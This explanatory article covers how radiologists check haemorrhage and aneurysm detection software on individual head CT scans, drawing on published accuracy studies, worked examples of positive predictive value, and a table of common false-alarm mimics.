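# How radiologists oversee AI tools on individual head CT scans

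## What does it mean to oversee an AI tool on a single head CT?

A head CT (computed tomography of the head) is a stack of thin X-ray cross-sections from the base of the skull to the crown. Emergency departments order one for a patient with a head injury, a sudden severe headache, or weakness or confusion that might mean a stroke. It is the first-line scan for suspected bleeding because CT is widely available, fast and highly sensitive to fresh blood, according to the meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images, reads the slices and writes the report that the treating doctors act on.

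Many hospitals now run machine-learning software on the same head CTs that radiologists read. Case-level oversight means checking the software's output on one patient's scan, and acting on its errors, while doctors are still deciding that patient's care. Much of this is ordinary careful reading, but the radiologist now has to watch for the software's errors as well as her own. The software can also change which scan she opens first, where on the image she looks and, with the newest products, what the report contains before she starts writing.

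### From the scanner to the signed report

In an invented but ordinary case, a 76-year-old man who takes an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting, has fallen at home, hit his head and become drowsy. On his scan, bone is white, brain is grey, the fluid around the brain is nearly black, and fresh blood is brighter than brain. The radiologist looks first for intracranial haemorrhage (ICH), which is bleeding inside the skull, either in the brain or in the spaces between the brain and the bone. She also looks for early ischaemic change, a faint darkening where a blocked artery has starved the tissue of blood; mass effect, where blood, swelling or a tumour pushes the brain out of place; and hydrocephalus, where fluid that cannot drain enlarges the chambers inside the brain.

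Time matters for all of these. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* puts deaths from ICH at up to 40 per cent within 30 days, particularly when diagnosis or treatment is late. Early diagnosis affects neurosurgical evaluation, intensive care planning and the reversal of anticoagulants, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*. The man who fell needs that reversal urgently, but nobody has a reason to counteract his anticoagulant until somebody sees the blood. A false report of bleeding can also harm a patient, by denying him an anticoagulant he needs or sending him to a neurosurgical unit unnecessarily.

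Reading an emergency CT takes up little of the wait for a result. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a multicentre study, cites an average of 5.9 hours from the request for the scan to the radiologist's final conclusion, compared with about eight and a half minutes to read a normal brain scan and 13 to 14 minutes to read one with a haemorrhage. Scans can wait a long time in the radiologist's queue. According to the same study, a haematoma, the collection of escaped blood, grows mostly in the first 6 to 24 hours, so a few hours in the queue can use up the period when treatment could help most.

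In *Real world validation of an AI-based CT hemorrhage detection tool*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2023) describe testing VeriScout, software that checks head CTs for haemorrhage as they arrive, on 527 consecutive scans at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney. The scanner sent the images to a local server, which removed the patient's identity from them and sent them to a cloud computer, where a model classified haemorrhage as likely or unlikely. If haemorrhage was likely, a symbol appeared beside the scan in the radiologist's worklist, the list of scans waiting for a report. A small picture with a box around the suspect region also appeared in the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), the software in which radiologists view images, and the nominated radiologist received an email. Results came back within 10 minutes, most of which was upload time. A misconfiguration initially prevented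 11 scans from being processed, but the platform detected the failure and staff could rerun them.

Whether or not the tool has flagged the man's scan, the radiologist then opens it, goes through the slices, and compares them with any older scans and with the description of the fall in the request. If she finds a dangerous bleed, she telephones the emergency team at once. She writes her report, which becomes final when she signs it.

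### What different tools leave to the radiologist

The Sydney system combined several functions that hospitals can also buy separately. Reordering the worklist changes when the radiologist reads a scan but leaves the whole interpretation to her. It can make detection much faster. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review, cites a deployment in which the median time to detection of ICH fell from 512 minutes to 19. But every scan that moves up the queue pushes others back, so a bleed that the tool misses may wait longer than it would have without the tool. A radiologist who has come to trust the ordering may also open an unflagged scan expecting it to be normal. Wang and colleagues therefore seem a little too optimistic in arguing that this kind of triage carries "minimal if any risk" when the algorithm fails, on the grounds that the scan then gets standard care.

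An overlay marks a place on the image. Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI in Radiology*, distinguish detection, which typically puts a box around a suspicious region, from segmentation, which traces its outline. Other overlays are heat maps of the areas that most influenced the model's answer. The radiologist must still decide whether the marked region is blood. VeriScout's false alarms included a meningioma (a tumour of the brain's lining), calcium deposits, and shrunken brains that the model mistook for old bleeding, and in several cases the reviewers could see no cause. The overlay also can't show a bleed the model missed. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, points out in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that such tools can slow radiologists down, because they must find each detection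 and decide whether it is real.

Some tools alert clinicians directly by email or telephone, possibly before any radiologist has looked at the scan. The clearest example is in stroke care, where software searches a contrast scan of the arteries for a large blockage. The workflow review cites a cohort in which the stroke team was alerted 22 minutes sooner than under standard care. The radiologist must read the scan quickly enough to confirm or withdraw the alert before colleagues commit to a treatment.

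Drafting tools go furthest. They use vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text. AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners, Mosaic acquire Cognita Imaging* describes an American application that drafts preliminary results on X-rays and head CTs for physicians to confirm. In a November 2026 press release, *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency*, the developer, Mosaic Clinical Technologies, reports about 1.7 million CT drafts by 22 October, covering the head and other parts of the body. These models remain investigational, and radiologists use them under a research protocol. The same month, a2z Radiology AI announced that its product had been certified under the EU's medical device rules for triage, detection and report drafting on CT, including head CT. In December, a2z Radiology AI (2026) named a European distributor and noted that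 American regulators had not cleared the drafting product. Both companies leave the final report to the radiologist, who in practice has to verify every statement in the draft and read the full scan to find anything the draft omits.

### The accuracy terms

A tool's sensitivity is how often it flags scans that have the finding, and its specificity is how often it leaves scans without the finding unflagged. In Sydney, VeriScout had a sensitivity of 92 per cent and a specificity of 96 per cent. Calculating either figure requires an answer key. At St Vincent's, a neuroradiologist, a specialist in brain imaging, reviewed every scan, and a third radiologist helped to settle the cases where she disagreed with the original report. Their key counted old bleeding and pinpoint bleeding as haemorrhage, so a tool designed to find only fresh, sizeable bleeds would score worse against it, even if it found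 those bleeds just as reliably.

A radiologist reviewing a flag wants to know the tool's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its flags that are correct. PPV depends heavily on prevalence, the share of scans in a setting that contain the finding. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, a study of 682 injured patients, found intracranial haemorrhage (ICH) in 38.4 per cent of major-trauma scans and 9.6 per cent of minor-trauma scans. If a tool had the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, a larger proportion of its flags would be false in the minor-trauma group, because more of those scans show no ICH. The minor-trauma patients were also older, averaging 73 years against 42, so an elderly man who has fallen at home will often belong to that group.

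### A definition of oversight

Radiologists need more than accuracy figures to decide what to do with a flag. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general framework for overseeing AI, with head CT as one of its worked examples. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields, held partly in response to laws that require human oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. They found that filling it in exposed weak points, such as two overseers in the hiring example who might each leave the job to the other. They did not test whether a hospital that adopts the framework catches more errors.

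Under one definition, human oversight is a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. For oversight to be deliberate, someone must assign the role, train the person who holds it and give it a place in the organisation, so a tired doctor happening to spot a mistake does not count. Oversight is effective if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A radiologist's signature under an AI draft shows that she had the chance to intervene, but gives little evidence of whether harm became less likely.

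The framework divides oversight into layers. In the real-time layer, a person corrects or stops single outputs before they cause harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report for one patient. Systemic oversight involves checking many cases for problems such as drift (a change in the model's performance over time), and may lead to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. The radiologist on shift works in the real-time layer and provides information for the other layers when she reports a fault she cannot fix herself.

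At every layer, the overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides, intervenes, and then monitors again, because the intervention may have changed the situation.

### The loop on a head CT

In an appendix, Gaube and colleagues describe the real-time layer of oversight for head CT. The reporting radiologists oversee the tool during live clinical work, identifying inaccurate, misleading or incomplete outputs so they can intervene before the patient is harmed. They have authority to ignore, correct or override its outputs and to begin an urgent escalation, for example to neurosurgery.

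Suppose the tool has returned a clear result for the man who fell, meaning it processed his scan and raised no flag, but the radiologist sees a thin bright rim between his brain and skull. VeriScout missed a thin subdural haematoma, which is a bleed in this same place, in the Sydney test.

| Step | What the head CT example includes | The man who fell |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Flags, overlays and confidence scores; the images themselves; clinical context and older scans; known weaknesses of the tool | The rim is on the images, the tool raised no flag, and he takes an anticoagulant |
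| Assess risk | Likelihood and severity of immediate harm; the radiologist's own confidence under the current workload | An untreated bleed could grow quickly |
| Decide | Human judgement, with preset escalation rules for critical findings | She trusts the rim over the clear result |
| Intervene | Override or ignore the output, re-examine a region, reorder the reading, seek a second opinion, escalate | She reports a haemorrhage and telephones the emergency team |

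The appendix also lists ways the loop can fail: automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when available evidence contradicts it), alert fatigue, inappropriate reliance under time pressure, delay when human and machine disagree, and uncertainty about when to intervene. The supporting technology can fail too, with misleading heat maps, badly calibrated confidence scores or images that never reach the AI server.

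This scheme relies heavily on disagreement. When the radiologist's judgement conflicts with the AI output, she perceives more risk and looks harder. If she and the tool both miss the rim, there is no conflict, and nothing in the loop prompts her to look again. Her oversight can therefore correct only the AI errors she can see for herself.

Gaube and colleagues treat "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person can hold at the same time. The radiologist is a user when she takes the tool's help in finding blood and an overseer when she judges whether that help was any good, and she may do both within the same minute. A simpler head CT example earlier in the paper names a senior radiologist and a clinical safety officer as the overseers, which adds oversight by someone other than the person reading the scan. In the appendix, the real-time check depends on the person reading the scan, so anything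 that impairs her reading, such as fatigue or repeated interruptions, also impairs the check.

### What the overseer needs

On this account, successful monitoring requires that cues reach the radiologist in time and in a form she can use, that she notices them, and that she interprets them correctly. A worklist that marks only positive scans fails the first condition, because a missing symbol could mean either a clear result or a scan that the software never received. Whether she notices a thin rim of blood depends on her attention and training and on how the viewer presents the slices. Even if she notices the rim, she may mistake it for an image artefact, partly because the tool raised no flag.

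The radiologist must also be able to act. For Gaube and colleagues, this includes her authority and skill, her willingness to intervene, her grasp of the situation and her coordination with others who share the responsibility. The intervention has to be feasible, given the time and effort it takes and the risk of getting it wrong. A radiologist alone on a night shift may have full authority to seek a second opinion on the rim but no colleague awake to give one, so she has to decide from the images in front of her whether to make the call.

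## How often is the AI wrong, and how much does a flag or a clear result tell the radiologist?

Where bleeding is rare, a haemorrhage tool can be right about more than nine scans in ten and still be wrong about most of the scans it flags. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 93 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but close to what commercial products achieve in published studies.

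### The same tool in two hospitals

Suppose one hospital scans nearly everybody who arrives with a knock to the head or a bad headache, and 3 per cent of its scans show ICH. Out of 1,000 scans, 30 show bleeding, and the tool flags 27 of them. It also flags 7 per cent of the 970 scans without bleeding, or 68 false alarms. The radiologist receives 95 flags, of which 27 are correct, a PPV of about 28 per cent. The other 905 results are clear, but 3 of them are missed bleeds.

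A second hospital takes severe injuries and patients recovering from brain surgery, and 30 per cent of its scans contain bleeding. The tool flags 270 bleeds and misses 30. Because only 700 scans have no bleeding, false alarms fall to 49 and PPV rises to about 85 per cent. But 30 of the 681 clear results, about 4 per cent, are missed bleeds.

| Scans with bleeding, per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | PPV | Clear results | Misses among the clear results |
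|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27 | 68 | 28% | 905 | 3 (0.3%) |
| 100 | 90 | 63 | 59% | 847 | 10 (1.2%) |
| 300 | 270 | 49 | 85% | 681 | 30 (4.4%) |

In the first hospital, nearly three in four of the tool's flags are likely to be false, while about one clear result in 300 misses a bleed. In the second, most of the same tool's flags are likely to be right, but about one clear result in 23 misses a bleed. A radiologist who works in both would be wrong to trust clear results as much in the second as in the first.

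Clear results in the first hospital are so often right partly because few of its patients have a bleed. Software that never flagged a scan would be right about 97 per cent of the time there. The illustrative tool's clear results are right 99.7 per cent of the time, which is a real gain, but a figure of 97 or 98 per cent in a brochure means very little unless the reader knows what proportion of the patients had a bleed.

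The same arithmetic works for a single patient. A scan with bleeding is about 13 times as likely to raise a flag as a scan without (90 per cent against 7), so a flag multiplies the odds of bleeding by about 13. A clear result divides them by about 9. Suppose the drowsy 76-year-old on an anticoagulant had a 15 per cent chance of bleeding before anyone looked at his scan. A flag would raise that to about 69 per cent, and a clear result would lower it to about 2 per cent, which is still far too high to leave his scan unread. The calculation also assumes that the tool finds all bleeds equally well. If it finds thin ones less often, a clear result is weaker evidence against the thin rim that worries the radiologist than against a large clot.

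In *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence–based Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection on Emergent Noncontrast CT Images*, Seyam, Weikert and colleagues (2022) studied an early deployment of a commercial tool at a Swiss university hospital in 2019 and 2020. Of 3,017 emergency scans, 14.3 per cent contained ICH. The tool had a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent, a specificity of 93.9 per cent and a PPV of 70.5 per cent, close to the figure of about 68 per cent calculated for the illustrative tool at that prevalence. The hospital's radiologists said that the false alarms did not disrupt their work because most were easy to recognise, so a low PPV need not take up much time.

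*Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* calculates that PPV passes 85 per cent when 35 to 37 per cent of patients have bleeding. It argues that, at that level, emergency physicians and neurosurgeons could start reversing anticoagulants on a flag alone while they wait for the radiologist to confirm the bleed. That seems too permissive, because 10 to 15 per cent of flags would still be false, and any of those patients on anticoagulants would lose their protection for nothing. A radiologist who opens a flagged scan at once can usually confirm or rule out a bleed within minutes.

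### Three haemorrhage tools in Moscow

*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, published in August 2025, compared software and radiologists on the same scans from routine clinical practice. Between April 2022 and December 2024, three commercial products processed 439,542 head CTs from 67 inpatient centres in Moscow. Every month the investigators randomly selected 80 scans for each active product. Two radiologists, one with six years of neuroradiology experience and the other with more than fifteen, re-read them to establish the reference diagnoses. The final sample included 3,409 scans, of which 1,101 (32.3 per cent) showed ICH.

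The hospital radiologists had access to the AI results when they wrote their reports, but didn't have to look at them. The study therefore compares the software alone with radiologists who could use it, and can't show how well those radiologists would have done without it.

| | AI tools alone | Radiologists with AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.91% | 98.91% |
| Specificity | 87.35% | 99.83% |
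| Misses | 45 | 12 |
| False alarms | 293 | 4 |

The tools' combined PPV was 78 per cent, even though they raised a false alarm on one in eight scans without bleeding, because a high share of the patients had bleeding. If the tools kept the same sensitivity and specificity in a hospital where 3 per cent of scans contain ICH, their PPV would be about 19 per cent.

Comparing PPVs alone also hides a large difference between two of the products, because they were tested at different prevalences. Celsus flagged 97.4 per cent of bleeds but also about a quarter of the scans without bleeding. Third Opinion flagged 93.2 per cent of bleeds and fewer than one in twelve of the scans without bleeding. Their PPVs were close, at 79 and 82 per cent, because 48 per cent of the scans in the Celsus sample contained bleeding, compared with 26 per cent in the Third Opinion sample. At the Third Opinion sample's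 prevalence, Celsus would have had a PPV of about 59 per cent.

The most useful numbers for an overseer come from scans on which the radiologist and the software disagreed. The tools flagged 305 scans that radiologists had reported as free of bleeding, and 12 of those flags, about one in 25, were right. Radiologists reported bleeding on 49 scans that the tools had cleared, and they were right about 45. Radiologists were therefore usually right when they disagreed with the tools, but dismissing every flag they disagreed with would have meant missing 12 bleeds.

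These 12 were the only bleeds the radiologists missed. Three-quarters were small, and several were old or in areas altered by surgery. One was an epidural haematoma (a bleed between the skull and the brain's outer lining) in a 45-year-old man who had fallen after drinking. The AI's correct flag was available each time, and the investigators do not know why the radiologists did not use it.

They recommend that radiologists verify every flag, possibly at the end of the shift so that alerts don't interrupt their work. At the Moscow rate, radiologists would re-examine about 25 disputed scans to find each missed bleed. Checking at the end of the shift is a sensible way to catch small or old bleeds, but a fresh bleed may need attention sooner.

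### Could both have missed the same bleed?

All 45 bleeds that the Moscow tools missed appeared in the radiologists' reports, and the tools had flagged all 12 that the radiologists missed. The paper calls this "complete complementarity" and takes it as a sign that people and software fail for different reasons. If so, radiologists and software together would catch nearly every bleed.

The numbers are too small to support that explanation. The tools missed about 4 per cent of all bleeds. If their errors were unrelated to the radiologists' errors, they would be expected to miss about 4 per cent of the 12 bleeds the radiologists missed, which is half a scan. By chance alone, they would miss none of the 12 about six times in ten. The paper's confidence interval allows for as many as 3 shared misses. The hard cases also look similar, since radiologists and tools both had trouble with small bleeds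 and with subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is blood in the fluid-filled space around the brain. Unrelated errors would still make the software a useful second reader, but a radiologist can't assume that it will detect whatever she overlooks.

Two experts re-read every scan in the sample, including those that both the radiologist and the software had called negative, so in principle they could have found a bleed that both had missed. But they could see the original report and the AI result. An expert who knows that two readers found nothing may look less hard at a faint bright line, and a bleed that both missed is likely to be faint. Hiding both results from the experts would have made the design stronger. The investigators also dropped scans on which the experts could not agree, which excluded some of the most doubtful images. The count of zero shared misses therefore means that the experts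 recognised none.

Other studies cannot detect bleeds that both the radiologist and the tool missed. In the Swiss deployment, Seyam and colleagues judged the tool against the radiologist's signed report, so if both missed a bleed, the tool's clear result counted as correct. If the tool flagged a bleed that the report left out, the flag would have counted as wrong. High agreement with radiologists is therefore weaker evidence of the tool's accuracy when their reports are incomplete.

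A conference talk on the Moscow project gives different figures from the paper. Carey's *Study reinforces radiologist role in ICH diagnosis* previews the talk, for the December 2025 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The talk covers the same number of scans and the same 67 hospitals, but it puts the tools' false alarms at 92 times the radiologists' number, while the paper puts them at 73 times. The higher ratio matches a count of 368 false alarms in a footnote to one of the paper's tables, but the rest of the paper uses 293. The talk's abstract also mentions "overlapping errors" that limit what a combined approach could achieve, while the paper reports zero. Neither source explains the discrepancy. The paper's main figures are the better ones to use because its counts of agreement and disagreement fit 293 exactly, but the conflict over shared errors is another reason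 to treat the paper's count of zero shared errors with caution.

### Aneurysms at Northwell

Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) reports a test of an aneurysm tool from the Israeli company Aidoc at Northwell Health, a large American hospital network. The tool ran on 3,856 CT angiograms, which are CT scans of the arteries taken after an injection of contrast. Unlike those in the Moscow study, the radiologists could not see the software's answer. An aneurysm is a bulge in a weakened artery wall. It can burst and bleed around the brain, but many cause no symptoms for years, so there is usually more time to catch a missed aneurysm than a missed haemorrhage.

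The AI tool found 84.6 per cent of the aneurysms, and the radiologists found 71.8 per cent. When the radiologists reported an aneurysm, they were right 92.7 per cent of the time, compared with 78.2 per cent for the tool. Russo reports in *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* that the tool produced 101 findings that were missing from the radiologists' reports, and that specialist neuroradiologists confirmed 55 of them. The radiologists found 30 aneurysms that the tool missed.

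At Northwell, more than half of the tool's extra findings were real, compared with one in 25 of the disputed flags in Moscow. The finding and the scan were different, but so was the radiologists' role. Nobody at Northwell had considered the tool's suggestions and rejected them. The Moscow radiologists had the chance to do so, and where they looked at the flags, the disputed ones were those they had judged false.

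The aneurysm tool also kept a fairly high PPV even though aneurysms were uncommon. The published figures imply about 195 aneurysms, or 5 per cent of the scans, and a specificity near 99 per cent. At the same prevalence, the illustrative haemorrhage tool, with a specificity of 93 per cent, would have a PPV of only about 40 per cent. When a finding is rare, lowering specificity by a few points makes a much larger share of the flags false.

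The sensitivities of both the tool and the radiologists are probably overestimated. The specialists reviewed only the scans on which the two differed, so they would not have found any aneurysm that both missed. The 195 aneurysms consist of 110 that both found, 55 that only the tool found and 30 that only the radiologists found, so the total includes none that both missed.

The main result, a 39 per cent increase in detection, is what the radiologists would have gained had they accepted every correct extra finding. The 12 misses in Moscow show that radiologists do not always act on a correct flag. Shlomit Goldberg-Stein, the lead author, concludes in O'Sullivan (2026), *AI complements radiologists to help improve brain aneurysm detection*, that radiologists who use AI "will outperform those who do not", but the study did not test that.

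A second product shows a similar pattern. AuntMinnie's *AANS* (2025) describes research on more than 11,000 CT angiograms in which RapidAI's software found a "substantial number" of aneurysms that radiologists had missed.

Results at Northwell varied with the setting. Among inpatients, the tool added 18 real aneurysms and 7 false alarms. Among outpatients, it added 4 real aneurysms, and most of its extra findings were false. Matthew Barish, a senior information officer at Northwell, suggested to Russo that inpatient and emergency scans are more complex, which leaves more for the software to find. Differences in aneurysm prevalence may also have contributed.

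### The spread between products

The meta-analysis of intracranial bleeding detection found that commercial systems had an average sensitivity of 89.9 per cent and an average specificity of 95.1 per cent, but individual results vary widely. Weissflog, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, found sensitivities from 68.2 to 99.7 per cent and specificities from 83 to 97.7 per cent across 32 studies of 13 products. A tool with a sensitivity of 68.2 per cent misses almost one bleed in three.

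Some of this spread is unrelated to the product. The meta-analysis lists three studies of Aidoc's haemorrhage tool, with sensitivities of 68, 87 and 89 per cent. The hospitals had different patients and may have run different versions of the software. Weissflog and colleagues also found that most companies use "ICH" interchangeably for bleeding within the brain tissue and for any bleeding inside the skull. A radiologist who reads "95 per cent sensitivity for ICH" therefore needs to know which meaning the company intends, because a thin subdural haematoma counts only under the broader one.

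There is also less evidence than the number of products suggests. Only about a fifth of the 32 studies were prospective, meaning the investigators planned the test before collecting the scans. Six of the 19 products on the reviewers' list had no published study, and no company disclosed its internal validation. *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2024), a single-centre study, gives the lack of prospective testing as the reason it was done.

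### Why accuracy falls in local use

Tools usually do worse in a hospital than on the collections of scans that developers use for testing. In the meta-analysis, commercial products lost an average of about 8 percentage points of sensitivity and 3 of specificity. In a hospital where 3 per cent of scans contain bleeding, the fall in specificity adds about 31 false alarms per 1,000 scans, while the fall in sensitivity adds only two or three misses. The radiologist will soon notice the extra false alarms but may never learn of the misses.

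Much of the loss comes from differences in the mix of patients. In the meta-analysis, commercial tools detected about 95 per cent of bleeds within the brain tissue but only about 84 per cent of subdural ones. If a developer tests a tool on scans with many large clots in the brain, and a hospital then uses it mainly on elderly people who have fallen, whose bleeds are often subdural, sensitivity will drop even though the software has not changed. False alarms also rise when a hospital sees many patients with old strokes or previous surgery.

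Images also differ between hospitals, which choose different radiation doses and different methods of reconstruction, the computation that turns raw X-ray measurements into slices. *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection with varying dose* reports that Aidoc's commercial aneurysm software gave inconsistent results when these settings changed. American regulators had cleared the software for aneurysms above 5 mm, but the European hospital in the study ran it on aneurysms of any size, so American test results for larger ones would have been a poor guide to its performance there.

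A study's exclusion rules can also make a tool look more accurate than it is in practice. The Moscow investigators excluded scans with severe artefacts and scans on which the software had made a technical error, which a radiologist on shift cannot do. If a tool detects 90 per cent of bleeds on the scans it processes but returns no result on 3 per cent of scans, it will flag only about 87 per cent of the department's bleeds.

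Accuracy may also change after installation. The specificity of Celsus tended to rise while it was in use in Moscow, while the other two products stayed stable. A radiologist who learned to distrust Celsus's flags in the first months might have been too sceptical later.

For these reasons, Goldberg-Stein recommends testing a tool locally before radiologists use it, as Northwell did by running the software with its output hidden. Such a test can measure PPV fairly quickly, because every flag is a case to check. Measuring sensitivity takes much longer. If a hospital finds that its tool flagged 27 of 30 bleeds, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 73 to 98 per cent. The Moscow investigators calculated that they needed 864 bleeds to measure sensitivity to within 2 percentage points. At a prevalence of 3 per cent, a hospital would have to scan nearly 29,000 patients to collect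 that many, and someone would have to re-read the scans the tool had cleared to find the bleeds it missed.

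## What must the radiologist check when the AI flags a scan, clears it or returns nothing?

Local testing tells a department how accurate its tool is on average, but not whether the result for a particular scan is correct. A flag may mark something that only resembles blood, or only one of several bleeds. The software may clear a scan that contains a bleed too thin or too faint for it to detect. If the worklist shows no result, the software may never have received the images.

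### Matching the result to the scan

Before interpreting a result, the radiologist confirms that it belongs to the images she has open. A patient who gets worse overnight may have two head CTs a few hours apart, and the result from the first doesn't apply to the second. She compares the name, date and time, then checks which series the software processed. A series is one set of slices computed from the X-ray measurements, and scanners usually produce several, some thick and some thin. At Esbjerg in Denmark, the scanner sent only 5 mm slices to a bleed detector called RAPID ICH (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, 2026), so a clear result there applies only to those slices. A 5 mm slice averages everything within its depth, so a 2 mm smear of blood can blend into the surrounding brain.

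The radiologist also needs to check that processing has finished. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting*, which describes software for abdominal CT, reports that results took an average of 2.8 minutes from the start of the transfer, but the slowest took 46.5 minutes. A radiologist who opens an urgent scan immediately may finish reading it before the AI result arrives.

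The scan must also fall within the tool's intended use, as set out in the manufacturer's instructions. Bleed detectors are generally meant for scans without contrast, and have often been tested on a narrower range of scans than their instructions cover. *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Neuroimaging Pathways*, a review, notes that a validation of Qure.ai's head CT algorithms left out children under seven and postoperative scans. At Poitiers in France, Mabit, Lepoittevin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*, tested a Qure.ai product on injured adults. They report from experience, without figures, that it worked less well in patients with shunts or pressure probes, whose metal spoils the image. Wang and colleagues, however, found that VeriScout, the Sydney tool, was no less accurate when they included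 postoperative scans and scans with severe artefacts, even though its training data had contained neither. Since products differ this much, a result on a recently operated head deserves extra doubt until the department has checked its own tool on such patients.

The last check is image quality. If the patient moved so much that the radiologist cannot exclude a thin bleed, a clear result from the AI doesn't exclude it either, and the patient may need another scan.

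### Testing a flag against the mimics

The radiologist starts by checking the spot the overlay marks on the original slices, but she also needs to look beyond it. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a test of Aidoc's haemorrhage tool on 2,153 emergency scans in Geneva, with the tool's output hidden from the radiologists. One patient had calcium on both sides of the brain in the basal ganglia, which are clusters of grey matter deep inside it. The heat map marked only the right side. Anyone who looked only there would have missed the matching calcium on the left, which was the best evidence that the marked spot was harmless.

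CT measures the density of each point in the image in Hounsfield units, with water at 0. Brain measures roughly 20 to 40, freshly clotted blood roughly 50 to 90, and calcium usually well over 100. The neuroradiologists at Esbjerg counted a bright area as haemorrhage if it exceeded 60 units and had no alternative explanation. Ruling out other explanations takes most of the work, because density alone can be misleading. When a speck of calcium is smaller than the slice is thick, the scanner averages it with the surrounding brain, and the reading can drop into the range of blood. The same speck measures much higher on a thin slice.

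Viewing the scan in other planes helps with sloping structures. The tentorium is a sheet of dura, the brain's outer lining, that separates the main part of the brain from the cerebellum below. Because it slopes, a horizontal slice cuts it at an angle and shows a broad bright haze that could be mistaken for blood. On a coronal slice, which is parallel to the face, the tentorium is a thin line, and blood lying on it appears as a thicker layer, usually on one side. The falx, the fold of dura between the two halves of the brain, causes a similar problem. Checking an older scan can be faster, since a bright spot that looked identical two years ago is not a fresh bleed.

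| What the tool may have marked | What points away from fresh blood |
|---|---|
| Calcium in the falx, basal ganglia or choroid plexus (the tissue that makes the brain's fluid) | Very high density on thin slices; often in the midline or on both sides; no swelling around it |
| Thickened dura | A smooth, even band that follows the membrane in the coronal plane |
| Beam hardening, an artefact that dense bone causes | Straight streaks or bands beside or between thick bones, which cross anatomical borders |
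| Motion | A doubled or blurred skull edge on the same slices; absent on a repeat scan |
| A dense venous sinus (a large draining vein) or another vessel | A tube that continues on neighbouring slices, with a density similar to other vessels |
| Tumour, such as a meningioma | A rounded mass, sometimes with a broad base on the dura; present on older scans |
| Postoperative change | Lies at the operation site and matches the first scan after surgery |
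| Residual contrast | The patient recently had an injection of contrast; the brightness fades over the next day or so; a dual-energy scan can separate iodine from blood |

The most likely mimic depends on the product and the patients. Thickened dura accounted for 35 of the 101 false alarms in Geneva and 71 of the 203 at Esbjerg, where calcium in the choroid plexus accounted for another 58. In Poitiers, calcium was the most common cause, with 16 of 46. Seyam and colleagues traced 37 of their 157 false alarms to earlier operations or strokes, and found no reason for one large flagged area across the opening at the base of the skull.

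The signs in the table can fail. A tumour may have bled, and an operation site may contain new blood on top of the expected residue, so the radiologist has to check whether the mimic explains all of the brightness. Some mimics are also emergencies themselves. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* (Endler, Ouaret and colleagues, 2026) covers 495 scans from Salzburg, taken within 48 hours of a procedure to reopen a blocked brain artery. The tool raised 46 false alarms, of which 19 were vessels. In one patient the bright vessel was an artery that was still blocked after the procedure had failed. His doctors already knew this, but in a newly arrived patient, dismissing such a flag as "only a vessel" could mean missing a stroke. A venous sinus that is much denser than the other vessels may also contain a clot.

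Another Salzburg patient had a small bleed with nearly the same location and shape as that blocked artery. The tool marked it correctly, but the radiologist's report left it out. Twelve more false alarms were patches of healthy brain that looked bright only because the dead tissue around them had darkened. Radiologists made the same mistake in 7 of their 11 false reports of bleeding, so their agreement or disagreement with the tool is weaker evidence than usual for this mimic. Comparing the patch's density with that of normal brain elsewhere on the scan can help distinguish it from a bleed.

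### Two analyses of failures

The older of two useful failure analyses, *Diagnostic Accuracy and Failure Mode Analysis of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Voter, Meram and colleagues, 2021), tested Aidoc's tool on 3,605 consecutive emergency head CTs from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, acquired in the second half of 2019. A neuroradiologist had already reported each scan. Where the tool disagreed with that report, a resident (a radiologist in training) and a second neuroradiologist decided which was correct.

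Of the 3,605 scans, 349 contained ICH. The tool raised 74 false alarms and missed 27 bleeds, for a sensitivity of 92.3 per cent and a PPV of 81.3 per cent. Harmless dense structures caused 77 per cent of the false alarms. The original neuroradiologists made 4 false reports of bleeding and missed 6 bleeds, according to Ridley's *How well can AI software spot intracranial bleeding on head CT?*

Voter and colleagues also found that the tool performed worse in patients with earlier neurosurgery, and that its performance varied with the type and number of bleeds. They used a computer to measure texture and other image features, but found no systematic difference between the scans on which the tool and the neuroradiologist agreed and those on which they disagreed. A radiologist therefore can't infer from a crisp image that the result is reliable. The tool has changed since 2019, and the study,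 like the one at Northwell, didn't count bleeds that both the tool and the neuroradiologist missed.

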